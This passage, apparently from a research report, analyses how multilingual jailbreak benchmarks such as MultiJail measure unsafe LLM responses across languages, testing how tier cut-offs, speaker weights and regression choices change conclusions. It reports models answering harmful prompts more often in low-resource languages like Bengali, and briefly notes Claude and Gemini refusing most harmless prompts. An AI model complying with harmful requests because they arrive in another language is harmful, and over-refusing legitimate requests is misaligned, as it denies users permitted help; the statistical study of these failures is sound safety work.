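A major limitation of speaker counts is that they include people who don't use the model. OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT in mainland China when Deng and colleagues ran their tests, so the largest number in the table is also the least realistic. Differences in use can easily outweigh differences in population. In the table, Bengali has about 11 times as many unsafe responses as Korean. If a hypothetical 20% of Korean speakers used the model in Korean and 2% of Bengali speakers used it in Bengali, the totals would be about 0.6 million for Korean and 0.7 million for Bengali. A developer with usage records by language should use those instead of speaker counts. Outsiders usually can't see these records, so they should call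 a result based on speaker counts potential exposure.

The table also counts some people more than once, so the 2,272 million speakers are not all separate people. Someone who speaks both Korean and Chinese is counted for both languages and might type in either. Worldmapper, a project that maps population data, warns that for this and other reasons the speakers of all the languages in a territory usually don't add up to its population.

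Multiplying one rate by a language's total number of speakers also assumes that the rate is the same for every variety of the language. Blasi and colleagues make the same assumption for most languages and call it an oversimplification. They had finer data for systems that answer spoken questions, which performed about 10% worse for speakers of Coastal Swahili in Tanzania than for Swahili speakers in Kenya. Unsafe rates could vary in the same way, but MultiJail has only one set of Swahili prompts, so it can't show whether they do.

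### Between counting people and counting languages

A plain average gives Javanese and Chinese equal weight, while a speaker-weighted one gives Chinese 17 times as much. Neither is obviously fair. Blasi and colleagues offer a formula that covers both and everything in between. They define the demand for technology in a language with *n* speakers as

*demand = n^τ ÷ (the sum of n^τ over all languages)*

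The researcher chooses the exponent τ (tau), a number from 0 to 1. At 1, demand is proportional to the number of speakers, and at 0, every language has the same demand. Blasi and colleagues then multiply each language's demand by the quality of its technology, on a scale from 0 to 1, and add up the results. A total of 1 would mean that every language has perfect technology.

The same weights work for unsafe rates. Here are the averages over the nine languages at three values of τ.

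| τ | Weight of Chinese | ChatGPT's average unsafe rate | GPT-4's average unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (languages count equally) | 11% | 10.2% | 6.0% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 9.3% | 5.7% |
| 1 (speakers count equally) | 52% | 7.4% | 5.0% |

GPT-4 comes out safer than ChatGPT at every value of τ, so that comparison doesn't depend on a view about fairness. The choice of which language to fix first can depend on that view. Eliminating unsafe responses in one language lowers the average unsafe rate by that language's weight times its unsafe rate. For GPT-4, the reduction is largest for Bengali until τ reaches about 0.9, and for Chinese above that. For ChatGPT, it is largest for Bengali at every value of τ.

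Blasi and colleagues found larger shifts across the world's languages. Weighting by speakers favoured Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish, which technology already serves fairly well. Giving more weight to languages regardless of their number of speakers favoured very small ones, including North Sami and Warlpiri. A balance between the two approaches gave higher priority to languages such as Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba, which have many speakers but poor technology.

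τ expresses how much a small language should count, so a researcher can't derive it from data. Someone who believes that every language community is owed the same protection will choose a value near 0, and someone who wants to prevent the most harm will choose one near 1. It seems best to report the average at both τ = 0 and τ = 1. Neither average includes languages that nobody has tested. For example, MultiJail has no unsafe rate for Warlpiri, so Warlpiri doesn't affect the average even at τ = 0.

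### Text per speaker

Dividing the amount of text in a language by its number of speakers shows how under-provided the language is. The table uses the March 2026 web shares, Ethnologue's counts of all speakers, and an assumed archive of 2 billion pages. A different archive size would change all the figures in proportion.

| Language | Share of Common Crawl | All speakers (millions) | Pages per 1,000 speakers |
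|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 0.038% | Under 0.5 | Over 1,500 |
| English | 41.06% | 1,493 | 550 |
| Korean | 0.84% | 82 | 205 |
| Thai | 0.37% | 71 | 104 |
| Indonesian | 1.10% | 255 | 86 |
| Chinese | 4.99% | 1,183 | 84 |
| Arabic | 0.65% | 335 | 39 |
| Tamil | 0.049% | 86 | 11 |
| Tagalog | 0.010% | 87 | 2 |

Chinese has the second-largest web share in the table but fewer pages per speaker than Thai. Tamil and Tagalog have the fewest pages per speaker. A funder deciding where to collect more text could reasonably start from figures like these, but should first check whether the text is scarce online or Common Crawl has missed it. OBDILCI's whole-web estimate for Tagalog is 76 times Common Crawl's figure.

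The number of pages per speaker also depends on whether second-language speakers are counted. Dividing Swahili's pages by its 4 million native speakers instead of all 95 million speakers would make the language look about 24 times better resourced.

Text per speaker is no better than speaker count as a measure of how much training text a model gets in a language. Icelandic has at least 2.7 times as many pages per speaker as English, but a model trained on this archive would get about a thousand times as much English as Icelandic. Plotting unsafe rates against text per speaker would put Icelandic past English at the well-resourced end, though nobody should expect a model to be safest in Icelandic. Zamir and colleagues avoid this problem by plotting text and speakers on separate axes.

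## Grouping languages into tiers or fitting a continuous curve

To show how unsafe rates vary with resource level, researchers can sort languages into tiers and average the rates in each, as Deng and colleagues did for MultiJail, or keep each language at its own value and fit a line through all the points. Tiers are easier to read, but their averages depend on where the cut-offs fall.

### Moving one cut-off

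Suppose a study tests seven languages, with these invented shares of Common Crawl and unsafe rates.

| Language | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 4% | 2% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.08% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| Unsafe rate | 4% | 6% | 8% | 10% | 24% | 6% | 12% |

The next table keeps the upper cut-off at 1% and moves only the lower one.

| Lower cut-off | High tier | Medium tier | Low tier | Shape as share falls |
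|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 9% | 14% | Rises |
| 0.05% | 5% | 14% | 9% | Peaks in the middle |
| 0.015% | 5% | 12% | 12% | Rises, then stays flat |

Language E causes most of the difficulty because it has by far the highest unsafe rate and is close to a cut-off. Bengali is in a similar position in MultiJail.

A straight line fitted to all seven points, with the shares on a logarithmic scale, doesn't depend on the cut-offs. It rises by about 2.9 percentage points for each tenfold drop in share. But the slope's standard error, which measures how much the slope would vary by chance, is 2.8 points, so the data from these seven languages are consistent with either a rising line or a flat one. The tier averages don't show this uncertainty.

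Published studies divide the tiers in different places. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) tested models in 12 European languages and counted Polish and Czech as low-resource. Each had more than 1% of Common Crawl in the figures used in *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange, 2024), so both would be high-resource under MultiJail's cut-offs. For the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models, Krasnodębska and colleagues found an average unsafe rate of 2.0% in the high tier and 18.5% in the low tier. Moving Polish and Czech to the high tier raises these averages to 3.4% and 23.9%. The gap widens from 16 percentage points to 21, while the ratio falls from about nine to seven. The low tier still has the higher unsafe rate, which readers can check only because the paper gives a rate for every language.

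### What grouping costs

Medical researchers often group patients by a continuous measurement such as blood pressure, a practice statisticians have criticised. Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei (2006), in *Dichotomizing continuous predictors in multiple regression*, argued that splitting a measurement into two groups considerably reduces statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect. It also leaves some confounding in place when researchers use the grouped variable to adjust for another cause.

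In a companion article, *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, Altman and Royston (2006) reported that splitting a variable at the median loses as much statistical power as discarding a third of the data. In their example from a liver disease, a carefully developed model that kept bilirubin, a blood measurement, continuous explained 31% more of the variability than one that split it at the median.

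Using more groups loses less information. If the values follow a bell curve and the true relationship is a straight line, three equal-sized groups lose about a fifth of the information. In a study of nine languages, that is like losing almost two of them. *Categorisation of continuous risk factors in epidemiological publications* adds that a continuous analysis is usually the most efficient if the assumed curve fits the data.

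Choosing the cut-off after seeing the results is worse than fixing it in advance. Altman and Royston warn that picking the cut-off with the smallest p-value exaggerates the difference between groups and greatly raises the risk of a false finding. Deng and colleagues avoided this problem in MultiJail by taking their cut-offs from earlier work. *Poor handling of continuous predictors in clinical prediction models using logistic regression* reports that 56 of 67 medical studies that grouped a continuous predictor gave no reason for their choice of groups, so readers can't judge whether the results influenced it.

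One good argument for tiers is that they don't assume a straight line. If models were equally safe in every language above 0.1% and much less safe below it, tier averages would show the jump and a straight line would smooth it out. But tiers also assume that all languages in a group are equivalent and that any change happens at the boundary. *State of the art in selection of variables and functional forms* calls it incorrect to treat grouping as "model-free".

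Plotting every language as a point, with the tier averages drawn over them if desired, keeps most of the advantages of both methods.

### The any-language rate

Deng and colleagues also counted the prompts that got an unsafe response in at least one language of a tier. For GPT-4, this any-language rate was 5.71% in the high tier, 9.21% in the medium tier and 22.86% in the low tier. Adding a language to a tier can raise this rate but never lower it, so the comparison is fair only because each tier has three languages.

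If every language has the same unsafe rate *p*, and failures in one language are independent of failures in another, the rate for *n* languages is

*any-language rate = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If the unsafe rate is 5% in each language, the any-language rate is 9.8% for two languages, 14.3% for three, 22.6% for five and 40.1% for ten. The rate rises because more languages are counted, even though the model is equally safe in each one.

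A prompt that gets an unsafe response in one language often gets one in others. If GPT-4's failures in the three high-tier languages had been independent, the any-language rate would have been about 10.4% instead of 5.71%. This overlap slows the rise in the any-language rate as languages are added, but doesn't stop it. Across all nine non-English languages, the rate was 27.30%, higher than in the low tier alone, even though the other six are mostly safer.

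Tier size matters when researchers re-sort a dataset by another measure. Grouping MultiJail by Joshi class produces tiers of five, two and two languages, so the high tier could have the highest any-language rate simply because it is the largest. A researcher with the individual responses can correct for this by calculating the rate for every pair of languages within each tier and averaging the results. Without those responses, comparing average unsafe rates is better, because they don't automatically rise with the number of languages.

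### Why the scale is logarithmic

Kanepajs and colleagues fitted a continuous curve for the 24 official languages of the EU. In their data, English made up 43.79% of Common Crawl, about 10,000 times the share of Maltese (0.0044%). On a linear axis, German, second at 5.29%, would sit only an eighth of the way from zero to English, and the other 22 languages would be crowded between German and zero.

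A logarithmic scale spreads the languages out, but fitting a straight line to it means assuming that each tenfold drop in share has the same effect. That is plausible for skill in a language, because a model probably learns more from the first million pages than from the hundredth million. Burkert and colleagues' finding that translation quality closely follows the logarithm of web share supports this. Safety might not follow this pattern, for example if a model needed some minimum grasp of a language before it could recognise a harmful request.

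The logarithmic scale also reduces the influence of English on the fitted line. This influence is measured by leverage, which can reach 1 for a point that the line has to pass through. In a linear fit to the 24 untransformed shares, English has a leverage of 0.97, so the other 23 languages have almost no effect on the line's height at the English end. With logarithms, its leverage falls to 0.25, but Irish also has 0.25 and Maltese 0.29, against an average of 0.08. Together, these three languages account for about two-thirds of the squared spread in the logged shares, which determines how precisely the slope can be estimated.

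English, Irish and Maltese are unusual in ways other than the amount of text available. Safety training has concentrated on English, while in 2024 Irish and Maltese were the only official EU languages missing from both OpenAI's and Google's lists of supported languages for their chatbots. Yet Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, ran MultiJail on 61 model configurations and found that 22 were least safe in English. Refitting the line without English, and then without Irish and Maltese, would therefore help show whether the slope depends on these languages. Kanepajs and colleagues published their data and code, so others can run this check on their study.

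Languages with no recorded share are harder to handle, because zero has no logarithm. Leaving them out may remove the languages that matter most to a study of low-resource safety. Replacing zero with a small number makes the result depend on the number chosen. A language set to 0.001% would sit about two-thirds of a tenfold step below Maltese, while one set to 0.000001% would sit more than three and a half steps below it and affect the fitted line much more. It is safer to fit the curve to the languages with a known share and report the others separately, since many of them lack a share only because Common Crawl's detector can't recognise them.

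### The EU study

Kanepajs and colleagues drew 100 harmful prompts at random from OR-Bench, a dataset that tests whether models refuse harmful requests and whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones. They also drew 100 harmless prompts that look harmful. They translated both sets with Google Translate and gave them to five leading models of 2024. Another model, GPT-4o mini, then labelled each response as accepting the request, rejecting it or unclear.

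They used logistic regression, which suits outcomes that are either yes or no. It fits a straight line to the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the probability of an unsafe response divided by the probability of any other response:

*ln(odds of an unsafe response) = β₀ + β₁ × log(share)*

A negative slope β₁ means the unsafe rate rises as a language's share falls. The table gives each model's slope and what it implies. The p-values are adjusted for testing five models at once.

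| Model | Slope (β₁) | Adjusted p-value | Change in odds for a tenfold drop in share | Fitted unsafe rate at 1% share | Fitted unsafe rate at 0.01% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | −0.19 | Below 0.001 | +55% | 7.4% | 16.0% |
| GPT-4o | −0.15 | Below 0.001 | +41% | 6.2% | 11.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.10 | 0.369 | +26% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −0.10 | 0.367 | +26% | 1.3% | 2.0% |
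| Llama 3.1 405B | +0.06 | 0.369 | −13% | 4.4% | 3.4% |

The last three columns are converted from the published slopes and intercepts, and the conversion depends on the base of the logarithm. The paper gives only "log", but the base can be inferred from its p-values. With base ten, GPT-4o's slope would have a p-value of about 0.1. The natural logarithm gives a value below 0.001, as Kanepajs and colleagues report, and also reproduces their result for Gemini. With natural logarithms, a tenfold drop in share multiplies GPT-4o's odds by 10^0.15, or 1.41. Assuming base ten would give 1.16, an increase less than half as large.

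When a language's share falls from 1% to 0.1%, the 41% increase in the odds raises GPT-4o's fitted unsafe rate by only 2.4 percentage points, from 6.2% to 8.6%. Over the whole range, the fitted rate goes from 3.6% in English to 13.1% in Maltese.

The slope was statistically significant for only two of the five models, but this doesn't show that Claude and Gemini were equally safe in every language. Each gave only around 30 unsafe responses in 2,400, too few to estimate a slope well, and Gemini's slope could plausibly be as steep as GPT-4o's. Claude also rejected roughly 70% of the harmless prompts and Gemini roughly 90%, so both had little room to become less safe in any language. Llama's results are better evidence against a universal pattern, because its unsafe rate was high enough to reveal a slope like GPT-4o's, but it didn't show one.

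Kanepajs and colleagues found no significant link between a language's share and how often a model rejected harmless prompts. This makes it less likely that GPT-4o and Mistral refused fewer requests of every kind in smaller languages.

Translation is a more serious concern. A Latvian speaker checked 19 harmful prompts that GPT-4o had accepted in Latvian and found that two had become harmless in translation. One was originally about taking advantage of marginalised groups in business, but the Latvian version was about using those groups' advantages. Kanepajs and colleagues accept that such errors could invalidate borderline results. If Google Translate makes more of them in languages with less text, some of the slope reflects bad translation. Counting unclear responses as not unsafe could have the opposite effect, as with Llama2-chat's invalid responses in MultiJail.

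### 2,400 responses from 24 languages

Each regression in the EU study used 2,400 responses but only 24 different values of the share. All 100 Maltese responses have the same share, but they also have the quality of Google's Maltese, the amount of Maltese safety data and everything else particular to the language in common. Any of those other factors could worsen all 100 responses at once. Testing another 1,000 prompts would measure the Maltese unsafe rate more precisely but would not show whether a low share caused it.

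A rough formula shows how much this can matter. If each language has *m* responses, the effective number of independent ones is

*all responses ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)*

Here ρ (rho) is the intraclass correlation, which measures how alike responses in the same language are after allowing for the effect of share. If ρ is 0, all 2,400 responses are independent. At 0.01 they are equivalent to about 1,200 independent responses, at 0.05 to about 400, and at 1 to only 24. Correlations in practice can be well above 0.05. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) analysed 837 model responses about cultural values and found correlations of 0.27 within prompts and 0.19 within countries. Its main result was still significant after correcting for clustering, so clustering is a reason to redo the calculation but not enough reason to dismiss a finding.

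The most direct remedy is a model with language effects:

*ln(odds) = β₀ + β₁ × ln(share) + language effect + prompt effect*

The language effect lets each language's unsafe rate fall above or below the line for reasons other than its share. The model treats these effects as random draws from a normal distribution and estimates how widely they vary. If languages with similar shares have very different unsafe rates, the estimated variation is large and the slope becomes less certain. The effects have to be random because a separate, unconstrained constant for each language would explain every difference between languages, leaving none for the share to explain.

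The prompt effect accounts for some prompts getting unsafe responses in almost any language. Including it can make comparisons between languages more precise, since all the languages share the same prompts. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point about comparing models on shared questions, and recommends including terms for both the questions and their clusters.

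Another approach is to keep a simpler model and use clustered standard errors, but the choice of cluster depends on the question. *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution* (2026) clusters by test item, which suits its comparison of English with Spanish and Chinese on the same items. A study of how safety changes with resource level needs to cluster by language, because resource level varies only between languages. Clustered standard errors are unreliable with few clusters, so nine or ten languages are probably too few.

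The simplest solution is to calculate one unsafe rate per language and fit the line to those rates. Kanepajs and colleagues did this as a check. GPT-4o's unsafe rate rose by about 2.4 percentage points for each tenfold drop in share, and Mistral's by about 3.7. The adjusted p-values rose to 0.011 and 0.001, so both findings hold, but the evidence for them is weaker. Even these p-values may overstate the evidence a little, because languages aren't fully independent either. Sixteen of the 24 are Germanic, Romance or Slavic, and a model that handles Czech well will probably do better in Slovak.

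Collecting more responses in the same languages doesn't add points to a curve. Zhang and colleagues analysed 1.9 million responses to MultiJail, using a method from educational testing that separates a model's general safety from the difficulty of each prompt, the difficulty of each language, and any extra difficulty of a prompt in a particular language. The method is useful for finding which prompts fail in Bengali, for example. But a plot of language difficulty against web share would have only ten points, including English, which the method fixes at zero.

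The 22 configurations that were least safe in English also come mostly from two model families. Sixteen are versions of Grok and four are versions of DeepSeek, and many of these are the same model with different randomness settings. The result is therefore better evidence about a few model families than about a third of all models.

### Errors in the measure

Even a perfect regression uses a proxy for the dose. If the proxy is wrong at random, the line comes out too flat. Some languages that look low-resource really have more text, and some that look high-resource have less, so the two ends of the axis become more alike in their true resource levels, and therefore in their unsafe rates. For a straight-line fit,

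*expected slope = true slope × variance of true values ÷ (variance of true values + variance of errors)*

If a language's web share typically differs from its share of a model's training text by a factor of two in either direction, the estimated slope would be about 12% too shallow, given the spread of the 24 EU languages on a logarithmic scale. With errors of a factor of three, it would be about 30% too shallow, and GPT-4o's slope of −0.15 would correspond to a true slope of around −0.21. These figures are approximate because the formula is not exact for logistic regression. The same errors would flatten the slope much more in a study limited to the 12 medium-tier languages, whose shares differ by a factor of only about five.

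Random error in measuring resource level pushes the fitted slope towards zero on average. If the measure is poor, a flat curve is therefore weak evidence that resource level doesn't matter. Random error also can't explain why a study finds a consistent slope.

Systematic error can steepen the slope, flatten it or leave it unchanged. If Common Crawl undercounted every language by half, each point would move the same distance on the logarithmic scale and the slope would stay the same. If mislabelled pages inflated the shares of only the smallest languages, those points would move closer to the rest, and the slope would look steeper because unsafe rates would rise by the same amount over a shorter distance. If the crawl undercounted only the smallest languages, the slope would look shallower.

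Errors in measuring resource level are most misleading when they are correlated with unsafe rates. Suppose ten languages have equal amounts of training text, but the five with non-Latin scripts have higher unsafe rates because their prompts were badly translated. If the crawl also undercounts text in those five, the study will find that unsafe rates rise as resources fall, even though resources are equal. Adding more languages of the same two kinds would make the false slope look more certain. Fitting the curve separately for Latin and non-Latin scripts would expose the problem here, because the slope would disappear within each group.

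## One set of unsafe rates ranked four ways

A researcher can keep a study's unsafe rates and change only the measure of resource level. Any change in the curve then comes from the measure. MultiJail suits this test because Deng and colleagues published a rate for every language. They sorted the languages only by Common Crawl share, so the averages below for other measures and groupings are new calculations from their figures, which are for models from 2023.

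### The nine languages on each scale

| Language | ChatGPT's unsafe rate | GPT-4's unsafe rate | Common Crawl share, 2023 | Joshi class | All speakers (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 2.22% | 3.49% | 4.87% | 5 | 1,183 |
| Italian | 2.86% | 2.54% | 2.57% | 4 | 66 |
| Vietnamese | 7.94% | 4.76% | 1.03% | 4 | 97 |
| Arabic | 6.03% | 3.49% | 0.67% | 5 | 335 |
| Korean | 9.84% | 3.81% | 0.65% | 4 | 82 |
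| Thai | 18.10% | 5.08% | 0.41% | 3 | 71 |
| Bengali | 28.25% | 12.70% | 0.093% | 3 | 274 |
| Swahili | 7.94% | 6.35% | 0.0077% | 2 | 95 |
| Javanese | 8.57% | 11.43% | Under 0.1% | 2 or lower | 69 |

The web shares come from *ChatGPT Beyond English* (Lai, Ngo and colleagues, 2023), the source of MultiJail's cut-offs. Its table doesn't include Javanese, which Deng and colleagues put below 0.1%. The classes follow Joshi and colleagues, and the speaker counts are Ethnologue's for 2026. Lai and colleagues give older speaker counts, but the same three languages rank highest.

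Each rate is a percentage of 315 prompts, so a single response changes it by about 0.3 percentage points. GPT-4 gave 8 unsafe responses in Italian, 11 each in Chinese and Arabic, and 12 in Korean. These counts are too close to rank the four languages with confidence. It gave clearly more in Javanese (36) and Bengali (40).

The table has no column for pretraining tokens because OpenAI didn't publish per-language counts for these models, and the tokenizer estimates by Hayase and colleagues are too coarse to rank these languages. A public corpus has to substitute for the real training data.

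### What happens to the tiers

The next table sorts the same rates by three of the measures. The Joshi tiers follow the usual grouping, with classes 4 and 5 as high and classes 0 to 2 as low. Speaker numbers have no usual cut-offs, so the table divides the languages into three groups of three.

| Measure | ChatGPT: high / medium / low | GPT-4: high / medium / low |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl share | 4.3% / 11.3% / 14.9% | 3.6% / 4.1% / 10.2% |
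| Joshi class | 5.8% / 23.2% / 8.3% | 3.6% / 8.9% / 8.9% |
| Number of speakers | 12.2% / 8.6% / 9.8% | 6.6% / 5.0% / 6.3% |

ChatGPT's unsafe rate rises steadily as web share falls, so a reader of the first row would conclude that ChatGPT is least safe in the languages with the least text. Under the Joshi classes, the rate peaks in the medium tier, and the low tier is almost as safe as the high one. A reader of this second row would conclude that something goes wrong in medium-resource languages and might look for a cause, even though the pattern depends on how the languages are grouped.

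Only three of the nine languages changed tier. Arabic and Korean moved from medium to high, and Bengali from low to medium. The medium tier then contained only Thai and Bengali, the two languages in which ChatGPT was least safe.

GPT-4's curve changes less. Its unsafe rate still rises from the high tier to the medium one but then stays level, with 56 unsafe responses out of 630 in each of the two lower tiers.

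Ranking by speakers removes the trend. ChatGPT's average unsafe rate is 12.2% in the three most widely spoken languages (Chinese, Arabic and Bengali) and 9.2% in the other six. This comparison is fairer than one between three groups, because the line between the second and third groups means very little. Thai, Javanese and Italian all have between 66 and 71 million speakers, and Korean has only 82 million.

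*When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (2023), a study of language modelling in 252 languages, provides token counts from one public corpus. Its dataset has 420 million tokens of Bengali and about 1 billion each of Chinese, Vietnamese, Korean and Thai. The study capped each language at about 1 billion tokens, so those four are tied regardless of how much text they really have. ChatGPT's unsafe rate averages 9.5% across the four, compared with 28.3% in Bengali, and GPT-4's averages 4.3%, compared with 12.7% in Bengali.

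This agrees with the Common Crawl ranking, but it only compares one language with four others. Bulgarian and Danish also reach the limit, so Italian and Arabic very probably do too, which would put six of the nine MultiJail languages in a tie for first place. A capped corpus is fine for the study's purpose of training small comparable models, but it is a poor choice for ranking well-resourced languages.

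### Three open models

Deng and colleagues also published rates for three models that anyone can download, Llama2-chat, SeaLLM-v2 and Vicuna. Vicuna, the only one not yet introduced, was trained on people's conversations with ChatGPT and GPT-4 and had no safety training of its own.

| Model | Common Crawl tiers: high / medium / low | Joshi tiers: high / medium / low |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-chat | 2.2% / 4.6% / 1.7% | 3.7% / 1.4% / 1.9% |
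| Vicuna | 40.3% / 42.8% / 28.8% | 40.8% / 34.3% / 31.4% |
| SeaLLM-v2 | 4.9% / 12.0% / 20.8% | 9.2% / 15.2% / 18.3% |

SeaLLM-v2 is the only one of the five models whose unsafe rate rises from tier to tier under both measures. Changing the measure turns Llama2-chat's peak in the medium tier into a dip, mainly because Arabic and Korean, its two least safe languages, move up into the high tier. Vicuna's unsafe rate goes from a small peak to a steady fall. Both models gave so many invalid responses in some languages that neither curve is good evidence about safety, but a researcher who looked only at the averages could describe Llama2-chat's medium tier as its worst or its best, depending on the measure.

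### Two languages beside the cut-offs

Bengali can also change category when the measure stays the same. It has 0.0930% of Common Crawl in Lai and colleagues' table, just below the 0.1% cut-off, but it is medium-resource by the November 2024 shares that Yoo and colleagues used. Vietnamese has 1.0299% in Lai and colleagues' table, just above the 1% cut-off. *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (2024), a study of factual errors, lists it at 0.99% and counts it as medium-resource.

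The table below shows how each of these small changes affects the Common Crawl tiers. The last row restores the fourth tier that Lai and colleagues used for languages below 0.01%, with Javanese assumed to belong there alongside Swahili.

| Change | ChatGPT, from high to low | GPT-4, from high to low |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% / 11.3% / 14.9% | 3.6% / 4.1% / 10.2% |
| Vietnamese becomes medium | 2.5% / 10.5% / 14.9% | 3.0% / 4.3% / 10.2% |
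| Bengali becomes medium | 4.3% / 15.6% / 8.3% | 3.6% / 6.3% / 8.9% |
| Both become medium | 2.5% / 14.0% / 8.3% | 3.0% / 6.0% / 8.9% |
| Fourth tier restored | 4.3% / 11.3% / 28.3% / 8.3% | 3.6% / 4.1% / 12.7% / 8.9% |

Moving Vietnamese doesn't change the shape of either curve. Moving Bengali produces the same kind of peak for ChatGPT as the Joshi classes did, although the measure is still Common Crawl share. The steady rise in ChatGPT's published averages therefore depends on the 0.007-percentage-point gap between Bengali's share and the cut-off.

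The third row uses 2024 shares, but the models learnt from earlier text, so this row tests how fragile the curve is and shouldn't replace the first. The last row is harder to dismiss, because Lai and colleagues' full scheme was available when Deng and colleagues borrowed it. With all four tiers, both models are safer in the lowest-resource tier than in the one above it. If Javanese belongs in Bengali's tier instead, the unsafe rates have lower peaks, at 18.4% for ChatGPT and 12.1% for GPT-4, but both peaks remain.

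Deng and colleagues had a reasonable motive for using three tiers, since a fourth would have left very few languages in each. Nothing suggests that they chose the tiers to produce a rise. But a reader who sees three rising averages can't tell that a fourth tier would have turned the curve downwards.

### Leaving out Bengali

Removing one language at a time shows how much each result depends on it. Bengali matters most.

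| Measure | ChatGPT without Bengali | GPT-4 without Bengali |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl share (high / medium / low) | 4.3% / 11.3% / 8.3% | 3.6% / 4.1% / 8.9% |
| Joshi class (high / medium / low) | 5.8% / 18.1% / 8.3% | 3.6% / 5.1% / 8.9% |
| Speakers (most spoken / other six) | 4.1% / 9.2% | 3.5% / 5.7% |

Without Bengali, ChatGPT's average unsafe rate for the low tier falls from 14.9% to 8.3%, below the medium tier, so the averages no longer rise steadily from the high tier to the low tier. They still do if any one of the other eight languages is left out instead.

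GPT-4's high average unsafe rate in the low tier depends little on Bengali, because its rate in Javanese is nearly as high. Removing any one language leaves the low tier's average more than twice the medium tier's. The gap between the high and medium tiers is much less robust, shrinking to almost nothing without Italian or without Thai. This dataset therefore gives little support to the claim that GPT-4 is less safe in medium-resource languages than in high-resource ones.

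Both models look less safe in the most widely spoken languages when that group includes Bengali, but safer when only Chinese and Arabic are left in it. Because removing one language reverses the result, it isn't worth reporting as a finding about number of speakers.

ChatGPT's unsafe rate still peaks under the Joshi classes whichever single language is removed, so by this test the peak is more robust than the rise under Common Crawl share. But the Joshi medium tier contains only Bengali and Thai, so removing either one leaves a single language in that tier.

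Bengali's unsafe rate stayed high when Deng and colleagues ran ChatGPT three more times with some randomness in its choice of words. Bengali averaged 31.85%, with a standard deviation of 1.28 points between runs, and every other language except Thai stayed below 10%. Without Bengali, the low tier averaged 8.8% in those runs, still below the medium tier's 12.6%.

Bengali still belongs in the published results, because ChatGPT answered 89 of the 315 harmful prompts in that language. But the test shows that ChatGPT's low-tier average mostly reflects its results in Bengali. Deng and colleagues also found that unsafe rates varied by topic. ChatGPT's rate on questions about weapons was notably higher in Bengali than in other languages, and its rate on substance abuse was significantly higher in Thai. A general shortage of text wouldn't obviously produce such different weak spots, though small numbers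 of prompts on each topic might.

### Why rank correlations hardly notice

A rank correlation avoids cut-offs by comparing two orderings of the languages, one by resource level and one by unsafe rate. The usual version, Spearman's, runs from −1 to 1. It is −1 if the unsafe rate rises at every step down the resource scale and around 0 if the two orderings are unrelated.

This table ranks the languages by web share, from largest to smallest, and by ChatGPT's unsafe rate, from lowest to highest. We assume that Javanese has the smallest web share. Vietnamese and Swahili split fourth and fifth place because their unsafe rates are equal.

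| Language | Rank by share | Rank by unsafe rate | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Italian | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Vietnamese | 3 | 4.5 | 2.25 |
| Arabic | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Korean | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Thai | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Bengali | 7 | 9 | 4 |
| Swahili | 8 | 4.5 | 12.25 |
| Javanese | 9 | 6 | 9 |

The squared differences add up to 36.5. For *n* languages,

*agreement = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))*

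which gives 1 − 219 ÷ 720, or about 0.70. A small correction for the tie brings it to 0.69. The sign is negative when both quantities run from low to high, because more text goes with fewer unsafe responses.

Bengali, which determined the shape of the tier averages, contributes only 4 of the 36.5, and leaving it out strengthens the correlation slightly, from −0.69 to −0.74. Swahili fits worst, because ChatGPT was much safer in Swahili than the language's tiny web share would suggest.

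| Measure | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, exact share | −0.69 | −0.86 |
| Common Crawl, three tiers | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Joshi, six classes | −0.61 | −0.82 |
| Joshi, three tiers | −0.50 | −0.83 |
| Number of speakers | −0.23 | −0.06 |

On this evidence the Common Crawl tiers and the Joshi classes are almost interchangeable, at −0.64 and −0.61 for ChatGPT, even though their tier averages have different shapes. Part of the similarity comes from comparing three tiers with six classes. Merging the classes into three tiers weakens the Joshi figure to −0.50, because it puts Chinese and Arabic, from class 5, level with the three class 4 languages, and Swahili level with Javanese. (The exact class of Javanese hardly matters. Putting it level with Swahili changes the six-class figures by about 0.01.)

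Most of the explanation is that rankings and averages treat extreme values differently. Bengali ranks one place above Thai, and would still do so if its unsafe rate were 90%, whereas its full rate of 28.25% counts toward an average. Moving Bengali out of the low Common Crawl tier lowers that tier's average by 6.7 points. In the two-language Joshi tier it joins, Bengali contributes 14 of the average's 23 points.

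A rank correlation also reduces the whole curve to one number, so a steady rise and a steep rise followed by a partial fall could both give −0.6. It measures whether unsafe rates tend to be higher in languages with fewer resources, and by web share and Joshi class they do. To find out whether the languages with the fewest resources have the highest unsafe rates, readers have to look at the individual rates.

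Speaker numbers are the exception. They have almost no correlation (−0.06) with how the languages rank by GPT-4's unsafe rate. Italian has the fewest speakers of the nine languages and the lowest unsafe rate, while Bengali has the third most speakers and the highest rate.

### The rates of Yong and colleagues

Yong and colleagues grouped their languages by Joshi class, so their GPT-4 results can be used for the reverse test, regrouping from Joshi tiers to Common Crawl tiers. Lai and colleagues' table doesn't cover Hebrew or the four low-tier languages, so the Common Crawl column here uses medium for Hebrew and low for the other four.

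| Language | GPT-4's unsafe rate | Joshi tier | Common Crawl tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.58% | High | High |
| Chinese | 2.69% | High | High |
| Arabic | 3.65% | High | Medium |
| Hindi | 6.54% | High | Medium |
| Ukrainian | 2.31% | Medium | Medium |
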